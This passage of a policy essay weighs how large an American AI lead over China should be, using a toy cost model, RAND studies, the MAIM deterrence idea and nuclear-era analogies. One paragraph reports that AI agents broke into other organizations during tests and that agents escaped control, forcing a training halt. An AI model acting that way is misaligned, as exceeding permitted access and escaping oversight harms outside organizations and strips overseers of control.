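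Defenders of a lead can also say that American restraint achieves little if a less careful Chinese company builds the dangerous system anyway. An accident in Shanghai could harm Americans as much as one in San Francisco. Smith suspects that Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, worried far less about releasing its model than Anthropic did about releasing Mythos. This argument is persuasive if China would continue regardless of what America did, but much less so if American speed drives Chinese companies to move faster.

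Incidents in 2026 provided good evidence that companies can lose control of AI agents, but much weaker evidence that speed makes this more likely. The companies involved were competing hard, but there is no leading developer working slowly to compare them with. Anthropic's agents broke into other organizations during tests that the company had set up wrongly, and more careful checking might have caught such mistakes. But better controls might also have saved OpenAI time, because it had to halt training after its agents escaped. Safety therefore seems to trade off against speed for some precautions but not for others.

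### What a leader would do with a year

If the United States meets all four conditions and builds a superintelligence it can control, China may still build its own a year later, perhaps less carefully. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what supporters of a race would do during that year. They could sabotage Chinese projects by hacking, seek approval for air strikes on them, license the technology to Beijing, or just enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Gwern doubts that governments would choose the drastic options, and does not accept asking the AI for a plan as an answer. If China has the same technology by the end of the year, it is unclear what the United States has gained by being first.

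A partial answer in Amodei's second essay is that well-built AI is likely to be one of the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. The leader could also share its safety methods with China, which has its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI. Both ideas make a year's lead useful even if the United States doesn't stay ahead forever. They depend on safety methods that work on systems built elsewhere and on defenses that a country can put in place within months.

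Aschenbrenner's answer is the deal in step 6 of his plan, and Smith gives a reason China might accept it. Smith argues that because the Chinese Communist Party seeks power, it is much more likely to cooperate on safety if American capabilities are comfortably ahead. A government that thinks it can win has little reason to accept limits. This fits Chris McGuire's view that China is now too close to the frontier to concede much.

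The Cold War is poor evidence that a country with a lead can get its rivals to accept limits. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to put them under international control once a system of inspection was in place, and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its missiles in 1972, after it had caught up. Aschenbrenner cites the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that American leadership works, but the Soviet Union helped write the main treaty in the 1960s, when it had a large arsenal of its own.

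Chinese reactions so far also give Smith little support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Chinese negotiators would presumably be even more suspicious of an offer from a country that was about to become unbeatable. Once the United States reached that position, nobody could make it keep its promise not to interfere, so Beijing would have more reason to trust a deal made while it could still retaliate.

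## How large a prudent margin can be

Whether the last two premises hold may depend on whether the lead is three months or three years. Premise 4, that a margin covers the worst plausible case, favors a large lead. Premise 5, that the margin's downsides are smaller than the risk it removes, gets harder to defend with every month added. A cautious government therefore has reason to seek a margin but also to limit it, and a simple model of these tradeoffs can show where to stop.

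### Where to stop

Suppose a country has an estimated lead of *m* months. Its total expected cost is

*C*(*m*) = *H* × *P*(*m*) + *p* × *m* + *R*(*m*).

- *H* is the harm it suffers if it turns out to be behind.
- *P*(*m*) is the chance that it is behind despite its estimated lead.
- *p* is the price of each month of lead, including money, lost trade and skipped safety work.
- *R*(*m*) is the harm that comes from the rival's reaction.

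The best lead is the length at which another month would cause as much loss as it prevents. Every number below is invented to show how the model behaves.

Let *H* be 100 units and *p* be 1 unit a month, and suppose at first that the rival doesn't react. Errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months, as in the earlier confidence formula. Extending the lead from six months to seven lowers the chance of being behind from 2.3 percent to 1 percent. This reduces the expected loss from being behind by 1.3 units, while the extra month adds 1 unit, so it is worth doing. An eighth month would reduce that loss by only 0.6 units and still add 1. The best lead is about 6.8 months.

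A long lead probably alarms a rival much more than a short one, so this example sets the loss from the rival's reaction, *R*(*m*), at 0.25 × *m*². That loss is 2.25 units at three months and 36 at twelve, and including it reduces the best lead to about 4.9 months.

| Estimated lead | Chance of being behind | Total cost without a reaction | Total cost with a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
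| 3 months | 15.9% | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| 4.9 months | 5.1% | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| 6.8 months | 1.2% | 8.0 | 19.5 |
| 9 months | 0.1% | 9.1 | 29.4 |
| 12 months | 0.003% | 12.0 | 48.0 |

Once the rival reacts, a one-year lead is almost as bad as no lead at all. But the table also gives some support to people who favor a margin. When the rival reacts, a lead about two months too long is 3.5 units worse than the best one, while a lead about two months too short is 5.1 units worse. A government unsure of the right size should therefore choose a lead slightly longer than its best estimate.

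The expected harm from each month of lead depends on how the country gains it. Suppose each month gained by hurrying adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of losing control of a system, and that losing control would do 1,000 units of harm. Each month then adds one more unit of expected harm, and the best lead without a reaction falls from 6.8 months to 5.8. A country that gains its lead by stopping thieves from copying its models doesn't add this harm.

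### How common large surprises are

People who want a large margin usually stress how terrible it would be to fall behind. In this model that matters less than one might expect. If *H* is ten times as large, the best lead without a reaction goes from 6.8 months to only 9.4. With bell-curve errors and no reaction, the best lead is

*m* = *σ* × √(2 ln(*H*/(*pσ*√(2π)))),

where *σ* is the standard deviation and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Even a harm a million times as large would justify a lead of only about 17 months, because errors of that size almost never happen on a bell curve.

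The result changes if large surprises are much more common. Suppose the chance of being behind is

*P*(*m*) = 0.5 × (1 + *m*/3)⁻².

A country with an estimated lead of nine months then has a 3.1 percent chance of being behind, compared with 0.1 percent on the bell curve. The best lead hardly changes for the original harm of 100, at 6.7 months, but a harm ten times as large now raises it to 17.8 months.

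| Assumptions | Best lead if harm is 100 | Best lead if harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve errors, no reaction | 6.8 months | 9.4 months |
| Bell-curve errors, with a reaction | 4.9 months | 7.7 months |
| Common surprises, no reaction | 6.7 months | 17.8 months |
| Common surprises, with a reaction | 3.8 months | 8.8 months |

Only one of the eight cases supports a lead of more than ten months, and it requires an enormous harm, frequent large surprises and a rival that doesn't react. So someone who wants a six-month lead and someone who wants eighteen months disagree largely about how common big surprises are and what China would do.

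The record on surprises is mixed. DeepSeek's R1 did not put China ahead, but the first Soviet nuclear test came almost four years before the date the CIA had thought most probable. An error that large would be practically impossible under a bell curve with a three-month spread. AI that speeds up its own development could also turn a small hidden advantage into a large one. Since nobody can yet tell which curve is right, a government has a reason to hold a somewhat larger margin than the bell curve implies, but not to ignore the reaction to it.

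### Sabotage and preventive attack

The most damaging reaction would be a preventive attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a bid for superiority in AI would provoke one. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that if one country comes close to superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it loses control of the system, which may harm everyone, or keeps control and can dominate them. They conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". A threatened state could start with spying and covert operations that spoil a training run, then escalate to physical attacks on data centers. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction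 of the nuclear age. They think it already deters attempts to gain a monopoly, and they want governments to make it more stable.

They also reject an American crash program to win a monopoly. In an interview with Lawfare, Hendrycks said such a strategy isn't robust because no country can assume it will have a substantial lead. If he and his co-authors are right, premise 4 fails once a lead is large enough to provoke an attack, because it no longer protects the country that holds it.

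Three RAND researchers criticized the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, later restated the objections:

- Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.
- Intelligence on the rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack.
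- A country that expects an attack could try to reach superintelligence before it comes.
- Both sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and be ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

These are good reasons not to rely on sabotage to keep the peace, but they don't rule out an attempt. A cyberattack that ruined one training run and left the rest of the project intact could still set off a wider conflict. *R*(*m*) should include the expected harm from such an attack, whether or not the attacker achieves anything.

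Another RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), estimates the danger more directly. It examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study's four variables in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

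As a rough illustration, suppose China would suffer 100 units of harm if the United States gained a decisive advantage and used it. Suppose also that sabotage has an even chance of preventing this but would bring China 10 units of harm, mostly from retaliation. Sabotage then reduces China's expected harm if the chance of American domination is above 20 percent. Missile strikes that worked equally well but brought 40 units of harm would do so only above 80 percent, so covert sabotage is the more likely danger.

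If each month of American lead adds three percentage points to the chance of domination, sabotage becomes worthwhile at just under seven months, which is about the recommended lead in the first version of the cost model. If each month adds only one point, sabotage doesn't become worthwhile until the lead reaches twenty months. The United States can also raise that threshold by making sabotage less likely to work. If it spread out and protected its data centers so that the chance of successful sabotage fell from 50 percent to 20, the threshold in the three-point case would rise from seven months to almost seventeen.

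When two rival countries have much the same evidence, a lead that reassures one can alarm the other. If American and Chinese analysts both estimate an American lead of 6.8 months, with a standard deviation of three months, both are 99 percent sure that the United States is ahead. If the Chinese analysts want to be 95 percent confident that they aren't underestimating that lead, they add 4.9 months and prepare for a lead of almost a year.

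Burdette and Demelash find that the risk of attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think those advantages will come quickly and endure. This belief is very close to premise 2. An American official who uses premise 2 to argue for a large margin should therefore expect Chinese leaders who share the belief to react more strongly. If the belief raises both the harm and the damage from the reaction tenfold, the best lead rises from 4.9 months to only 5.3 on the bell curve, and from 3.8 to 4.3 with common surprises. Clark sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments, since a leader who understands how powerful AI may become is also more likely to consider an attack.

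So far China hasn't attacked over the American lead. Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which no moment of profound disadvantage is approaching. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, which would give a country that is behind time to respond. If he is right, the danger of attack from a lead of six or seven months is now small, and the model's reaction cost rises too steeply. That steep rise could quickly become realistic if Chinese leaders changed their minds about what AI can do.

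The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could reduce the danger. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she says the main risk lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She thinks a fast and transparent race would shorten that period. But a country seeking a margin has reasons to keep its methods secret, so it would probably race fast without being transparent. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the pace itself is the problem because companies and countries cut corners to keep up.

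The country that is ahead may also be the one that attacks. Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One likely reason is that a country that already has AGI knows what it would lose and may have better means of attack. The United States considered a similar attack in 1963 and 1964, when officials discussed striking China's nuclear facilities before its first bomb test, but decided against it. Shortly before the summit of September 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, called on American agencies to study options for stopping China from reaching AGI first, including strikes on its data centers. One of his reasons was that China might make a surprise breakthrough. The uncertainty in premise 1 can therefore support an attack as well as a margin. A government that has spent heavily on its lead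 may also be more willing to fight to keep it.

### The case for no upper limit

Some theorists of international politics doubt that a state should ever stop seeking more power. John Mearsheimer gives the classic argument in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Like Herz, he starts from states that have no authority above them and can't be sure of each other's intentions. He adds that nobody can say how much power is enough. A country might be safe with twice its rival's strength, or it might need three times as much, and it is even harder to say what it will need in ten or twenty years. Mearsheimer concludes that a great power's best way to be secure is to become so strong that no rival can seriously threaten it.

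Mearsheimer's premise fits AI well, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. A government that doesn't know the best lead still has some idea of the range. The best leads in the eight cases above range from about four to eighteen months, and each is finite because extra months eventually do more harm than good. Mearsheimer himself says great powers weigh the costs of expansion and the likely reactions of others before they act. He also thinks global hegemony is practically out of reach unless one state gains clear nuclear superiority, meaning it could destroy its rivals' ability to retaliate.

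In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues against the claim that AI will let an attacker disarm a well-prepared nuclear state. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons at sea. Fearon admits that none of this would help if AI could control people's minds, but he doubts that nuclear strategy would then be the main worry.

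Even a large advantage in everything else gives limited power over a nuclear state. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States. The United States has still been unable to make it give up its weapons.

Mearsheimer's argument still gives planners a reason not to treat any figure as permanent. A six-month lead might be enough while AI mostly writes software but far too short once it designs weapons. Planners should lengthen or shorten the margin as they learn more.

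Matthew Kroenig defends superiority on different grounds in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). In a nuclear crisis, both sides run a risk of war until one backs down. The side with the better arsenal would suffer less in a war, so it can accept more risk and should win more often. In his data on twenty crises, the superior state achieved its basic goals about half the time and the inferior state less than a fifth of the time. Kroenig also doubts that American superiority provokes much of a response. China kept a small nuclear force for decades even though the United States had thousands of warheads.

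If this carries over to AI, a longer lead would help in every crisis, even when Washington knows exactly where Beijing stands. But the evidence is disputed. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 coercive threats and found that states with nuclear superiority were no more likely to get what they demanded. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so how much each side cares about the issue matters at least as much as its strength. China also no longer keeps a small nuclear force. The Pentagon estimates that it roughly tripled its warheads between 2020 and 2024.

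In the cost model, a bargaining advantage reduces the cost of a lead. If each month of lead were worth a full unit in negotiations, the advantage would cancel that cost completely, and a longer lead would always be better if rivals did not react. With a reaction of 0.25 × *m*², the best lead would be only 5.4 months. So Kroenig's reasoning supports an unlimited lead in AI only if rivals hardly react.

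Kroenig's general point is still somewhat persuasive. Superiority may have benefits besides protection against error, and an account of premise 5 should include them, though not as precautions.

### Hedges other than a lead

A lead in frontier models reduces a government's chance of being behind. The government can also reduce the harm of being behind or the error in its estimates, and most ways of doing either alarm a rival less than a larger lead does.

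| Hedge | Worst case it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened networks | An AI-assisted cyberattack on power grids, hospitals or military systems | The rival's gains in industry, science and weapons |
| Secure nuclear retaliation | Invasion, a disarming strike or coercion over vital interests | Cyberattack and the seizure of disputed territory |
| Protection of model weights | A rival steals the best American model | A breakthrough the rival makes by itself |
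| Spare computing capacity | The rival proves to be further along than expected, but there is time to respond | A jump that becomes decisive within weeks |
| Better intelligence | Errors about systems and projects that leave traces | An unseen breakthrough, or a change in intentions |

In the bell-curve version of the model, better intelligence lowers the total cost more than protection against the harm of being behind. With a reaction included, the lowest possible total cost is 16.0 units, at a lead of 4.9 months. Halving the spread of errors from 3 months to 1.5 lowers it to 7.4 units, at a lead of 3.2 months. Halving the harm of being behind lowers it to 12.5 units, at a lead of 3.8 months. Washington should therefore pay up to 8.6 units for the better estimates, but no more than 3.5 for the protection.

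IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models. This is very little compared with the revenue American chip companies have lost through export controls.

Intelligence gathering helps less if the main danger is a breakthrough that leaves no trace. Hardened networks and a secure ability to retaliate are then more useful, because they limit the harm even from a breakthrough nobody saw coming. If surprises are common and there is no reaction, cutting the harm from 1,000 units to 100 shortens the best lead from 17.8 months to 6.7. The people who worry most about unknown dangers therefore have the most reason to invest in resilience.

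RAND researchers have proposed two strategies along these lines. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They say their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it. Mazarr would combine resilience with better intelligence and a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI projects. He would also have the United States keep investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind, a less demanding goal than a margin of superiority.

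Resilience is useful in a wide range of futures. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents IFP's proposals for measures meant to cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely. Hospitals with secure computers are better protected against ordinary criminals as well as China. An extra three months of lead has no comparable use if China turns out to be exactly as advanced as analysts thought, though it may bring commercial gains.

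Hardening data centers is more controversial. Hendrycks and colleagues consider fortified data centers destabilizing because a rival that is about to lose the ability to sabotage a project has a reason to act before the fortifications are finished. Burdette and Demelash favor dispersed and hardened data centers because attackers are less likely to try if they expect to fail. Mazarr adds that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on each side's ability to strike first.

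Whether hardening looks defensive probably depends on what else the country is doing. If the United States hardened its data centers while starting a crash program, Chinese planners would have good reason to think it was preparing to break away. Gradual hardening by both countries, with neither starting a crash program, would look more like defense. Hardening also works against covert attacks. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection, divides the ways to avert an attack into making it fail, threatening to punish it, and rewarding restraint. Hardening belongs to the first group, and punishment is a weak deterrent against sabotage that the victim can't trace.

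Anyone who steals a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it up, gets the model without having to train it, so one theft could wipe out much of a lead overnight. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the Superintelligence Strategy paper, recommends putting security against terrorists ahead of security against superpowers. That may be a sensible order if money is short, since terrorists are harder to deter, but it leaves the weights exposed to theft by a superpower, which matters most for a margin. Good protection preserves an existing lead with unusually few drawbacks, because it doesn't require American developers to go any faster. Like any added secrecy, it gives Chinese planners more reason to assume the worst, though some forms of verification could help.

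Only a lead protects against some risks. If AI speeds up its own development so much that the first country to reach a certain point pulls ahead permanently, spare data centers and better intelligence won't let the other catch up. Secure retaliation would still deter an invasion of the country that fell behind, but it wouldn't restore that country's economic and scientific position, and it might not protect Taiwan. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack, and that the delay before the defender has the same technology could matter.

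Defenders may also need a lead to harden their networks. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to them if they have it before attackers do. If finding and repairing the worst flaws in a power grid takes four months, a four-month lead over hostile hackers is valuable even when everyone's capabilities are known for certain. The right lead depends on how long repairs take, so faster repairs would shorten it.

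A US lead can offset a sudden Chinese breakthrough only if the breakthrough is no larger than the lead. If China made a larger jump, the harm would depend largely on how well the United States had protected its networks and its ability to retaliate.
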